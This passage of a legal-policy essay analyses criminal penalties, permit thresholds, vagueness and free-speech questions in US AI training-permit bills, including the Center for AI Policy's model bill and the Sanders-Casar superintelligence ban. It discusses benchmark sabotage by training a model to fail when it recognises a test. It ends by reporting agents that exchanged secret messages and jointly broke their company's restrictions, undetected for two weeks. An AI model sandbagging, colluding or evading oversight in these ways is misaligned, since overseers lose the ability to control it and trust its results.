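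Stopping is expensive, however. If the company's 50,000 chips sat idle for the 60 days the panel took to consider an application, the rent would be $180 million. A developer that expected to cross the line would therefore do better to apply before starting. But if it only feared crossing the line, it might be tempted to test less thoroughly.

*Fine-tuning an existing model.* Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually for a particular task. Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that both states add the computation used for fine-tuning to that used in the original training run. Read literally, such a rule could make a student responsible for a frontier model if they spent an afternoon fine-tuning a published model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research,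 but the exemption would not cover a student working at home for a start-up.

A rule based on the size of the modification avoids that result. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission's approach is that someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 5 billion tokens would take a thousandth of that. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original run used, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. SB 1047 instead set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

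*Several small runs that add up.* A developer might train one model in three stages, weeks apart, of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission treats later work by the same developer as part of the same model and adds the computation together. It also adds together the computation used to train two models if a developer merges their weights. The 2024 model bill refers only to the "final training run", which a developer could read as the last stage alone.

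Adding the stages together closes that loophole but makes it harder to decide who is guilty, because an engineer hired for the third stage might know nothing about the first two. A clear rule would require the permit before the stage that will take the total over the threshold, and punish only those who know the total. California's definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has begun training and *intends* to use enough computation, so the company in the opening case would qualify from the first day rather than the 58th.

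Under the 2024 model bill, a developer who wants to add features not in the original training permit must apply for another. Mowshowitz asks what counts as a feature. He consulted Google's Gemini chatbot, and under its interpretation even a new button for clearing the chat history would count, but a change that made the model faster or more efficient would not. He considered efficiency far more relevant to safety.

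The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts a new feature as a "substantial modification" only if it is a significant change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. A training permit raises a further difficulty, because models sometimes acquire abilities that their developers didn't plan. The model bill refers to a person who "wishes to add" a feature, which would probably not cover such abilities.

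### Does the law give fair notice?

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. Courts have long held that a criminal statute breaks this rule if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loosely worded that police, prosecutors and juries can apply it as they please. Lawyers call such a statute void for vagueness.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The phrase resembles the model bill's "capabilities that could pose major security risks". The comparison is only limited help to the accused, because the clause in *Johnson* failed mainly for making judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done.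 A jury in a training case could look at the finished model. But the engineer had to decide whether he needed a permit before the model existed, so he also had to imagine a typical result.

The government could reply that criminal law often depends on matters of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal antitrust law even though businesspeople had to judge which restraints of trade were unreasonable. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court applied a less strict vagueness test to economic regulation, partly because businesses can study the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. But the Court was less tolerant of vagueness in laws with criminal penalties than in those with civil ones, and stricter still where a law threatened free speech.

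A person whose conduct a law clearly covers generally can't object that the law would be unclear when applied to someone else. A company that plans to use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP is well over a threshold of 10^26 on any plausible count, so it could not rely on disputes about practice text as a defense, though a company that trained with 9 × 10^25 could.

A mental element can also save an uncertain law from being struck down, because it protects people who didn't realise they were breaking it. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court held void a Pennsylvania law that lacked one. The law made doctors performing abortions follow special rules if a fetus was viable or might be. Experts could disagree about viability, yet a doctor who judged it wrongly in good faith could still be convicted. A statute that imprisoned engineers for misjudging a model's future abilities, without requiring any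 fault, would have much the same defect.

However, the mental element has to apply to the uncertain fact. A requirement that the engineer "knowingly train" a model doesn't protect him if he can be convicted without knowing what makes the model illegal. A knowledge requirement also can't fix a phrase that has no clear meaning. If nobody can say where a "major" security risk begins, a jury can't decide whether the defendant knew he had reached it.

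An official ruling in advance offers more certainty. US companies can already describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department and ask for an opinion on whether it complies with the law against bribing foreign officials. The opinion should arrive within 30 days, and a favourable one creates a presumption that the transaction is lawful. An AI regulator could likewise tell a developer whether a planned run needs a permit. A developer who described its plan honestly and followed the ruling would have a strong defence, because in *Raley v. Ohio* (1959) the Supreme Court overturned convictions of witnesses who had relied on officials' assurances that they could refuse to answer questions. The ruling would not cover a run that later grew beyond the plan.

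The threshold may also change. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computation and spending thresholds but not lower them. A change could take effect only after 180 days and would apply only to duties arising later, so a training run that was lawful when it took place could not become a crime afterward. The 2024 model bill gives its agency more freedom, requiring it to review the thresholds every year and correct any it finds inadequate. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to pass a new statute before any agency could run an approval system.

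### Is a training permit a restraint on speech?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 model bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint bans speech in advance or requires permission for it, rather than punishing unlawful speech afterwards. US courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mowshowitz, who reported the remark, complained that critics of this kind object to everything, which may be fair but doesn't answer the legal point.

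Duffield's objection depends on treating training as speech, and the nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999, holding that source code, which people write and read, can be expression. It did not extend that holding to object code, the version that a machine runs. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

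Two other appeals courts agreed that code can be speech but gave weight to what the code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court said judges should consider an encryption program's practical function when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the unlocking, not any idea the code expressed.

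Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organisations, conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms and discuss them with one another, but they don't use a model's trillions of weights to explain ideas. For a permit law, the distinction between publishing code and running it seems even more important, because running code is closer to operating a machine than to describing one. Bernstein needed permission to publish his program. The engineer in the opening case could publish his training code and lecture on it, and would need a permit only to run it on 50,000 chips.

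The other side can argue that developers express themselves through training. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as protected editorial activity. He argues that an AI company makes similar choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should behave. His argument has some force, since two developers with identical chips can produce models whose outputs express very different views. Opponents could add *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. If a language model needs computation as a newspaper needs paper and ink, limiting computation may limit speech.

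A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is content-neutral because it applies regardless of the data or opinions involved. Courts usually uphold a content-neutral rule if it serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A capability test is easier to challenge, because officials may have to judge what a model can write about, such as the design of a pathogen. The clearest fair-notice objection to capability tests is therefore stronger when speech is at stake. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, warns that vague rules imposed in advance lead developers to suppress lawful outputs to stay out of trouble.

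Barthold's other main argument, that Americans have a right to receive information, fits limits on deployment better than limits on training, because an unfinished model has no users to receive information from it. The Cato Institute raised free speech concerns about the export controls on Mythos and Fable, but in that case users lost access to models whose output they could already read.

Even if training is speech, some permits are lawful. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an AI approval system as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing procedure with legal safeguards. The classic safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, and include a quick decision and prompt court review. The 2024 model bill partly provides these through a 60-day limit and appeals, first to a board and then to the courts.

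The bill's criteria for granting permits are weaker, because the agency would score applicants partly on their reputation and resources. Mowshowitz, who broadly supported the bill, feared that officials could refuse a company they disliked. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor too much discretion over permits for newspaper racks on city property. Duffield's objection would be strongest against these criteria if a court accepted that training is a form of expression. Drafters could answer much of it by listing the safety conditions and requiring the agency to grant a permit to anyone who satisfies them.

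A developer who believed the law unconstitutional could also begin training without a permit and raise the First Amendment at trial. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit because the city's permit law gave officials too much discretion. An engineer who relied on that precedent would be taking a considerable risk, since he would go to prison if the court decided that the First Amendment does not protect training a model as it protects marching.

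## Felonies and misdemeanours in the Center for AI Policy's model bill

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, an engineer who trained an AI model after the agency had refused a permit would face 10 to 25 years in prison. If nobody had applied for a permit, he would face at most a year, and perhaps no criminal penalty.

These figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's review of 10 April 2024. By his reading, section 15 of the bill creates the following crimes:

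| Act | Mental element | Grade | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order and failing to take steps within one's power to comply | Mowshowitz names none | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Training after the agency has refused a permit | Mowshowitz names none | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Breaking the conditions of a permit | Knowing | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Making a false statement in an application | Knowing | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
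| Claiming an intention to take safety precautions | Fraudulent | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | Mowshowitz names none | Misdemeanour | 6 months to a year, plus fines |
| Failing to meet a requirement | Reckless | Misdemeanour | 6 months to a year, plus fines |
| Submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Knowing | Misdemeanour | 6 months to a year, plus fines |
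| Sabotaging a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny | Intentional | Misdemeanour | 6 months to a year, plus fines |

Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, describes two of its other crimes in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the required form would commit a crime. So would agency employees who "willfully and intentionally" refused to perform their duties under the act.

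Mowshowitz's two ranges match two classes of crime in federal law, so the range of 10 to 25 years may not mean that a judge would have to impose at least 10. A Class C felony has a maximum sentence of at least 10 years but less than 25, and a Class A misdemeanour has a maximum of more than six months and up to a year. If the bill only assigned its crimes to these classes, the general sentencing statute would cap the felonies at 12 years and set no minimum. If it set a 10-year minimum, a judge could rarely go lower, even for an engineer who played a small part.

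### Felonies that only an applicant can commit

Only someone who has applied for a permit can commit four of the five felonies: defying a refusal, breaking a permit's conditions, lying on the application form and making false promises to the agency. A developer who never contacts the agency can commit only the fifth, which is defying an emergency order.

The felony of breaking a permit's conditions covers acts that differ widely in seriousness. The agency could require outside audits, security tests, limits on computation, watermarks or insurance. Suppose the permit for the run in the opening case allows 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the engineer lets the run continue for a day past that limit. The chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in a day, so he exceeds the limit by about 1 per cent. If he knows the limit, he commits a felony of the same grade as training a model after the agency has refused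 a permit.

Mowshowitz agreed that, in many cases, an engineer who disregarded permit conditions would not deserve a decade in prison, and he hoped prosecutors would pursue more senior people. He still guessed that the penalties were acceptable, because the government would have to prove knowledge or outright defiance. The bill leaves a lot to the prosecutor's judgment. Drafters could instead limit the felony to conditions that the permit identifies as essential to safety, and enforce the others with fines.

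The emergency-order felony applies even to developers who hold a valid permit. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work. Chilson writes that the head of the agency could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Even on Green-Lowe's account, one official's order could make previously lawful work a felony for two months.

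A person could commit this felony by doing nothing. An engineer who can stop the run but leaves it going has failed to take a step within his power, while a sales manager with no access to the machines probably hasn't. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's similar crime requires a wilful violation, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order at a hearing.

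Because several of these crimes depend on the agency's conditions and orders, the agency would partly decide what counts as criminal. Congress can delegate in this way. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of men who had grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit required by the Secretary of Agriculture's rules.

The 2024 bill is more unusual in how it would let the agency change its rules. A commenter on *RTFB*, the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review, describes a "one-way ratchet" in which the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will, but would have to make formal findings before making them easier. By tightening the rules, the agency could make more conduct criminal without a new vote in Congress.

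### False applications and rigged tests

Mowshowitz was unsure how to separate a false application, which is a felony, from a misleading one, which is a misdemeanour. The Supreme Court considered a similar distinction in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had said that he borrowed $110,000 from a bank. He had borrowed that amount, but further loans brought the total to $219,000. The Court held that the statute he was convicted under, which punishes false statements, does not cover statements that are misleading but true.

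Suppose a developer's model fails two of 12 safety tests for biological risk. If the developer writes in its permit application that the model passed all 12, it commits a felony, because the statement is false. If it writes that it "carried out 12 tests for biological risk" and omits the results, it commits a misdemeanour, because the statement is true but misleading. Either application could lead an official to the same mistaken decision.

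Other federal law might make the lighter grade irrelevant. The general statute on false statements, which carries a maximum prison sentence of five years, also punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from a federal agency by a trick or scheme. If a misleading application fits that description, a prosecutor could use the general statute instead of the bill's misdemeanour. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may choose between two statutes that punish the same conduct differently.

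Mowshowitz objects more firmly to classing benchmark sabotage as a misdemeanour. He considers it as bad as lying on an application, or worse, and thinks it has to be a felony. A developer who makes a model score 78 per cent on a benchmark when it could score 84 stays below the bill's 80 per cent threshold, avoids needing a permit and risks a year in prison. The same developer would risk at least 10 times as long for reporting the true score and lying elsewhere in the application.

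Mowshowitz is right that the offence should be a felony, but it would need careful wording. Removing virology papers from the training data will lower a model's score on a biology benchmark by making the model less capable in virology. A developer might do this to stay out of the high-concern tier, and the regulator should welcome the result. The felony should cover only developers who hide an ability the model has, for instance by training it to fail when it recognises the test.

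The misdemeanour of recklessness requires an actual failure as well as disregard for risk. Suppose a security chief hears that the access logs required by the permit may have stopped working, and doesn't check. He is guilty if the logs have stopped but not if they are working, though his behaviour is the same either way. Mowshowitz didn't love any of the options for a rule of this kind.

The bill relies on civil law for harm without fault. Developers would be strictly liable for damages, with an exception for bona fide error. They could not argue in their defence that nobody could have foreseen the model acting against their intentions.

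### Is it a crime to train without ever applying?

The main misdemeanour is "using or improving" a frontier model without a permit. Mowshowitz takes this to include a developer who never applies for one. However, the wording may not cover a first training run. The engineer in the opening case starts with random weights, so at that point there is no frontier model for him to use or improve.

A prosecutor could answer that training consists of many small improvements, so once the weights are capable enough to count as a frontier model, each further day of training improves a frontier model. The prosecutor could also argue that the company will test the model, and that testing is a way of using it. Under the first argument, however, the crime begins at a point in the run that may be hard to identify. The second argument fails if the company stores the finished model without testing it.

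Under the rule of lenity, American courts are supposed to decide in the defendant's favour when real doubt remains about what a criminal statute covers. The bill separately requires a permit to train a high-concern system, so training one without a permit would still be unlawful. But breaking a legal duty is a crime only if the law attaches a criminal penalty to it. The drafters could settle the question by adding the word "training", so that the offence covered "training, using or improving" a frontier model.

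The word "using" causes the opposite problem, because it may cover too many people. If a company deployed a chatbot built on a frontier model without a permit, a doctor who asked it about a drug would be using that model without a permit. Because the maximum sentence is only a year, a judge might accept strict liability and not require proof that the doctor knew the permit was missing. Mowshowitz thought mere use seemed different from improving a model. A legislature could protect ordinary users by requiring proof that they knew there was no permit, or by leaving use out of the offence.

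Whether the bill covers specialised models is also disputed. Chilson writes that it would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", while Green-Lowe's letter maintains that it explicitly exempts weather models. A weather forecaster who files nothing commits no offence if such models are exempt, but she may be committing the misdemeanour if the bill's short form for them is only a quicker way to get a permit she still needs.

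### The incentive not to apply

Mowshowitz disliked the incentives created by making it a felony to train a model after being refused a permit, but only a misdemeanour to train one without ever applying. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a developer will train her model whatever the agency decides. The agency refuses 40 per cent of applications like hers, and anyone who trains illegally has a 50 per cent chance of conviction. She would get 10 years for training after a refusal, the bottom of the felony range, and one year for training without applying, the top of the misdemeanour range. If she applies and receives a permit, she trains lawfully and risks nothing. Her expected time in prison is:

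- if she applies: 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years
- if she doesn't apply: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 years

Applying makes her expected sentence four times as long. The chance of conviction doesn't matter as long as it is the same in both cases. If the felony sentence is 10 years and the misdemeanour sentence is one year, applying is riskier whenever the chance of refusal is above 10 per cent. If the felony sentence is 25 years, that threshold falls to 4 per cent.

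A refused applicant who trains the model anyway is probably easier to convict, because she has told the agency who will train it, where and on which chips. If the chance of conviction were 80 per cent after a refusal and 20 per cent for someone who never contacted the agency, the expected sentence would be 3.2 years for the refused applicant, 16 times as long as the 0.2 years for the other person.

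Conditional permits add to the applicant's risk if she intends to ignore the conditions. If the chance of conviction is the original 50 per cent and the agency grants another 30 per cent of applications on conditions she would knowingly break, her expected sentence from applying rises to 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5 years.

This incentive affects only people who are prepared to break the law. A developer who would accept a refusal doesn't risk prison by applying honestly, but she could be charged with the misdemeanour if she trained without a permit. However, the agency most needs to hear from developers who would train even if refused, and the bill gives them a reason not to apply.

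A developer who plans to sell the model has less reason to avoid the agency, since she will eventually need a deployment permit. The incentive to avoid it is therefore strongest for someone who wants to use a model privately, though hiding 50,000 chips is difficult. If the agency discovers the run early, she cannot count on a maximum sentence of one year, because continuing the run after an emergency order would be a felony.

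Whether the crime is a felony or a misdemeanour matters less to a company. Under general federal sentencing law, the maximum fine for an organisation is normally $500,000 for a felony and $200,000 for a Class A misdemeanour that causes no death. Both are small compared with the $270 million cost of the training run in the opening case, although a court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

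### Why a refusal might deserve a heavier sentence

A defender of the bill could reply that a refusal letter proves the developer knew she needed a permit and knew officials had examined her plan and rejected it. If she then starts the run, she is openly defying them. Someone who never applied may have miscounted the FLOP or misunderstood the tiers. Refused runs are also likely to be more dangerous on average than runs for which nobody sought a permit, because some of the latter would have been approved.

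These are good reasons to punish a careless developer less, but they are much weaker when a company's lawyers advise in a memo that the run needs a permit and its chief executive starts it without one. The memo can prove her knowledge as well as a refusal letter could. By not applying, she also denied the agency the chance to find out whether the run is dangerous. Mowshowitz likewise sees no reason why someone who knowingly improves a frontier model without a permit should "get off light".

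One commenter on *RTFB* thought some of the penalties were too weak. Jules Robins, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, worried about light punishments for violations that "could well be pivotal".

### Possible repairs

Drafters could reverse the incentive by changing either sentence. The figures below use the original invented numbers, with a 40 per cent chance of refusal and a 50 per cent chance of conviction:

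| Sentences | Expected years if she applies | Expected years if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years after a refusal, 1 year for not applying | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 years for either | 2 | 5 |
| 10 years after a refusal, 5 years for knowingly not applying | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 years after a refusal, 1 year for not applying | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 years for either | 1 | 2.5 |

Making it a 10-year felony to knowingly fail to apply for a permit gives a determined developer a strong reason to apply. But it could also mean 10 years in prison for someone whose training run the agency would have approved. It could cover a newcomer who has never heard of the permit law, unless the drafters wrote "wilfully" instead of "knowingly", which would make other defendants harder to convict.

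The sentence for not applying can be shorter than the sentence for defying a refusal. If the chance of conviction is the same in both cases, it only has to exceed the chance of refusal multiplied by the sentence for defying a refusal. In the example, that is 0.4 × 10 = 4 years, so a five-year felony is enough.

Longer sentences are a poor remedy when people who don't apply are much harder to catch. If the chance of conviction were 80 per cent for defying a refusal and 20 per cent for not applying, the sentence for not applying would have to exceed 16 years, which is longer than the sentence for defying a refusal. If better detection raised the 20 per cent to 50, the threshold would fall to 6.4 years.

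A reduced penalty of two years for defying a refusal would also work in theory, but it would be more lenient on the most open violation in the bill and would barely change the developer's incentives.

The best fix seems to be a single offence of training without a required permit. Drafters could make it a felony for those who knew they needed a permit and a misdemeanour for those who were reckless, and leave honest mistakes to civil penalties. A refusal letter would then be evidence of knowledge, but would no longer turn a misdemeanour into a felony by itself. If any knowing violation carried five years, applying would be the safer choice unless it made conviction more than 2.5 times as likely. A judge could still give a longer sentence, within the maximum, to someone who had defied a refusal, although a large increase would again discourage people from applying.

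### Gladstone AI's action plan

*Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the page where the Center for AI Policy presented its bill in March 2024, linked the bill to a report by the company Gladstone AI. The State Department commissioned Gladstone in October 2022 to assess the risks of weaponised and misaligned AI, and Gladstone finished in February 2024 (beSpacific, *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*). The report drew on conversations with 200 people in governments, AI laboratories, cloud companies and safety organisations (Claims Journal, 2024).

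Gladstone divided its *AI Action Plan* (2024) into five "lines of effort". The Center said its bill corresponded to the fourth, which VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* describes as creating an AI regulatory agency and a framework for legal liability. Gladstone wanted this framework to balance catastrophic threats against the risk of holding back innovation, particularly by small developers.

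Gladstone proposed starting with interim measures such as export controls, and using the time gained to build up basic oversight and government capacity. The permanent legal regime and its regulator would come next, followed by international agreements. The Center's bill therefore gave Congress a draft of one of the plan's later stages.

The connection doesn't make Gladstone responsible for the criminal sentences in section 15. The Center praised Gladstone's plan as a whole but did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in it. Gladstone also did not recommend particular thresholds. In a comment on *On the Gladstone Report*, one of the plan's authors explained that its numbers were only examples of how to calculate consistent licensing thresholds, because the field was changing quickly. In a June 2024 guide, Gladstone AI (2024) called on Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower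 protections.

### What became of the bill, and the 2025 revision

The Center announced the bill on 9 April 2024, but it had no congressional sponsor when Chilson criticised it. The commenter who described the one-way ratchet counted at least 50 measures without precedent in federal law, and expected the draft to do more harm than good if enacted. Another commenter thought it was useful to have a serious bill ready for a crisis.

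Green-Lowe, who was responsible for writing and editing the model legislation, also thought Congress might act only after a disaster or a long public campaign. In May 2025, he described the bill as a "proof of concept" that gave policymakers something concrete to discuss. By then the Center had replaced it with the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which he called "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

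The Center for AI Policy probably dropped the criminal penalties, or at least stopped promoting them. Its *Release* (2024) listed "civil and criminal liability measures" among the first bill's main provisions. In 2025, the Center announced "liability reform", including a standard of care for AI developers, and did not mention crimes. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) specifies *civil* liability reform.

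Green-Lowe's longer account of the revision also does not mention criminal penalties. It describes lawsuits by the federal government when AI models create major security risks, and by groups of people who have suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster. If several companies or users contributed to a catastrophe, each could be liable for the whole loss. The revised bill could still contain a criminal clause that this account omits.

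The revision also changed what a permit is for, since the Center's announcement describes only permits to deploy a model. Making it a felony to train a model after being refused a permit would make little sense in that system, because the refusal would normally come after the training. Any crime based on the new permit would more naturally punish releasing a model without one. The revised bill keeps emergency powers. An order to halt training under those powers would need some penalty to enforce it, but that could be a civil fine.

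Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that the Center had about $150,000 left and would have to lay off its whole team at the end of the month unless it raised more money. The Center still offered the revised bill as a template and invited congressional offices to use any part of it without crediting the Center.

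## Prison terms in bills put before legislatures

The Center for AI Policy wrote its bill as a template for legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. At first they published only a summary, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, so the earliest articles describe that summary. The summary and the bill differ in how they define superintelligence and, it seems, in who would face prison.

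### Superintelligence and the traits that could lead to it

In their first summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September they had tightened the definition to require that the system exceed human performance across most domains, according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

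Suppose a system does better than people on 30 of 100 tasks, equally well on 45 and worse on 25. It probably counts as superintelligence under the first wording, because it matches or exceeds people on 75 tasks, but it doesn't under the second, because it exceeds them on only 30.

The newer definition, as the sponsors describe it, still doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with. A model that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most commercial lawyers would exceed human performance at that task only if compared with adults in general.

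The definition also covers a system that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test that ability directly, so a prosecutor would have to rely on simulations or evidence of the separate skills involved.

Another of the bill's bans would probably affect a company much earlier. It prohibits systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen's November article in Reason quotes the bill's definition of this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

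One trait is enough to make a system illegal. According to Schlangen, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and deployment includes using it inside the company. The ban therefore covers much more than training. An investor who pays for the run in the opening case is funding the system, and a cloud company that stores the finished weights may possess it. A company that used the unreleased model only to speed up its own research would still be deploying it.

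Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### The pause and the charter

Stan reports that the bill's pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more would start immediately, so it could apply to a run already under way. If the bill became law on the 30th day of the run in the opening case, the run would have passed 10^25 operations more than three weeks earlier, and the company's chief executive would probably have to stop it.

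The pause has no fixed end date, because it depends on fully staffing the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and government departments rarely fill every post. Leaving the department empty would prolong the pause, so even a President who disliked the law would have to appoint people and let them write rules to end it.

Developers would need a federal charter after the pause. US companies usually get their charters from a state, which doesn't assess how dangerous their products will be. The bill would treat AI developers more like national banks, which get their charters from a federal regulator that supervises them and can take the charter away.

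The company in the opening case would therefore break the law by training without a charter, even if the department would have approved its plan. The consequences for a chartered company that departed from its plan are less clear. The sponsors say in their summary that the penalties apply to violations of the bill's "pauses and prohibitions", a phrase that covers building a banned system more clearly than missing a filing.

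The department would keep some control over models after approving them. It could order a company to disconnect a potentially dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide.

### Who could go to prison

The sponsors' summary proposes up to 20 years in prison for "persons" who violate or try to violate the pause or the bans. Taken literally, "persons" would include every engineer who knowingly or recklessly worked on an unlawful training run.

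The bill as introduced appears to be narrower than the summary. Tom's Guide describes the people at risk as "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law. Schlangen, discussing the same penalties, refers to "policymakers at federally chartered AI companies". Both wrote after the sponsors had published the text and probably took these specific categories from it. The summary may use "persons" only to distinguish human beings from the entities that face dissolution.

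If the narrower account is right, an engineer at a chartered company would probably not face the prison term. He starts the run, but he doesn't decide that the company will build the model, and as an employee he is not unaffiliated. The chief executive is clearly a decision-maker, and the head of research, who chose the model's size, probably is too. The compliance lawyer advises others and may decide little herself, so she probably wouldn't face the prison term either.

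However, the company in the opening case has no charter, which could change the answer. "Unaffiliated" might mean working for no AI company at all, as a hobbyist does, or it might mean not working for a *chartered* company. Under the second reading, everyone at an unchartered company, from the chief executive to the engineer, is unaffiliated and could face 20 years in prison.

The broader meaning would make the law more coherent. If the clause covered only policymakers at chartered companies and people with no company, it would not cover the leaders of a company that ignored the charter requirement. It would also not cover the leaders of any company during the pause, if no company could get a charter until the pause ended. But under the broader meaning, an engineer's exposure to prison would depend on whether his employer had a charter, so he would have good reason to ask before accepting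 a job.

An engineer not covered by the clause could still be charged with helping someone who is, but recklessness would not be enough to convict him. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required the helper to intend to assist the crime, knowing in advance what it involved. An engineer who only suspected that the model had a banned trait would not meet this standard, although the same suspicion could be enough to convict his chief executive.

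He could also argue that Congress had deliberately left out ordinary employees. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Gebardi v. United States* (1932). A federal law punished people who transported women across state lines for sex, and the Court held that a woman who merely agreed to travel was not guilty of conspiring to break it.

A hobbyist would have less protection. He has no employer, so he is unaffiliated whichever meaning a court chooses, and the ban on precursor traits includes possession. If he downloads a published model, reads that it deceived people during tests, and keeps the file, a prosecutor could argue that he consciously ignored the risk that the model had a banned trait. A prosecutor might never bring such a case, but on this reading the hobbyist could face 20 years in prison for storing a model, while an engineer who trained it might avoid that penalty.

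The sponsors also want to punish attempts. American courts usually require proof that a person accused of an attempt intended the forbidden result. If a founder told investors that she was building superintelligence, her statement would provide much of that proof, even if she never succeeded.

### Dissolving a company and taking its assets

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which relies on the summary, defines this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently bars it from doing business. Tom's Guide later described a milder penalty, under which a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation.

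This difference matters most to a company with many businesses. If it lost only its permission to build AI, it could still run its search engine or sell phones. Dissolution would end those businesses and harm customers and staff who had nothing to do with the training run. If only the company that trains the model needs a charter, a large group could put its AI work into a subsidiary and risk losing only the subsidiary.

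Officials may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty. Since 1992, federal law has allowed the government to revoke the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering, it agreed to pay about $3 billion and accepted a limit on its American assets, but it stayed open. An AI developer would be similarly hard to close if hospitals and government offices were using its models.

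Forfeiture would be easier to carry out. In the opening case, the government could take the model's weights, which would cost the company $270 million to produce, far more than the $500,000 that is normally the maximum fine for an organisation's felony. The government might not get the 50,000 chips, because the company rents them and US forfeiture law generally protects an owner who didn't know about the illegal use.

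### The case for the bill

The sponsors base their argument largely on incidents in the summer of 2026, which they describe in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In July, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, got access to the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

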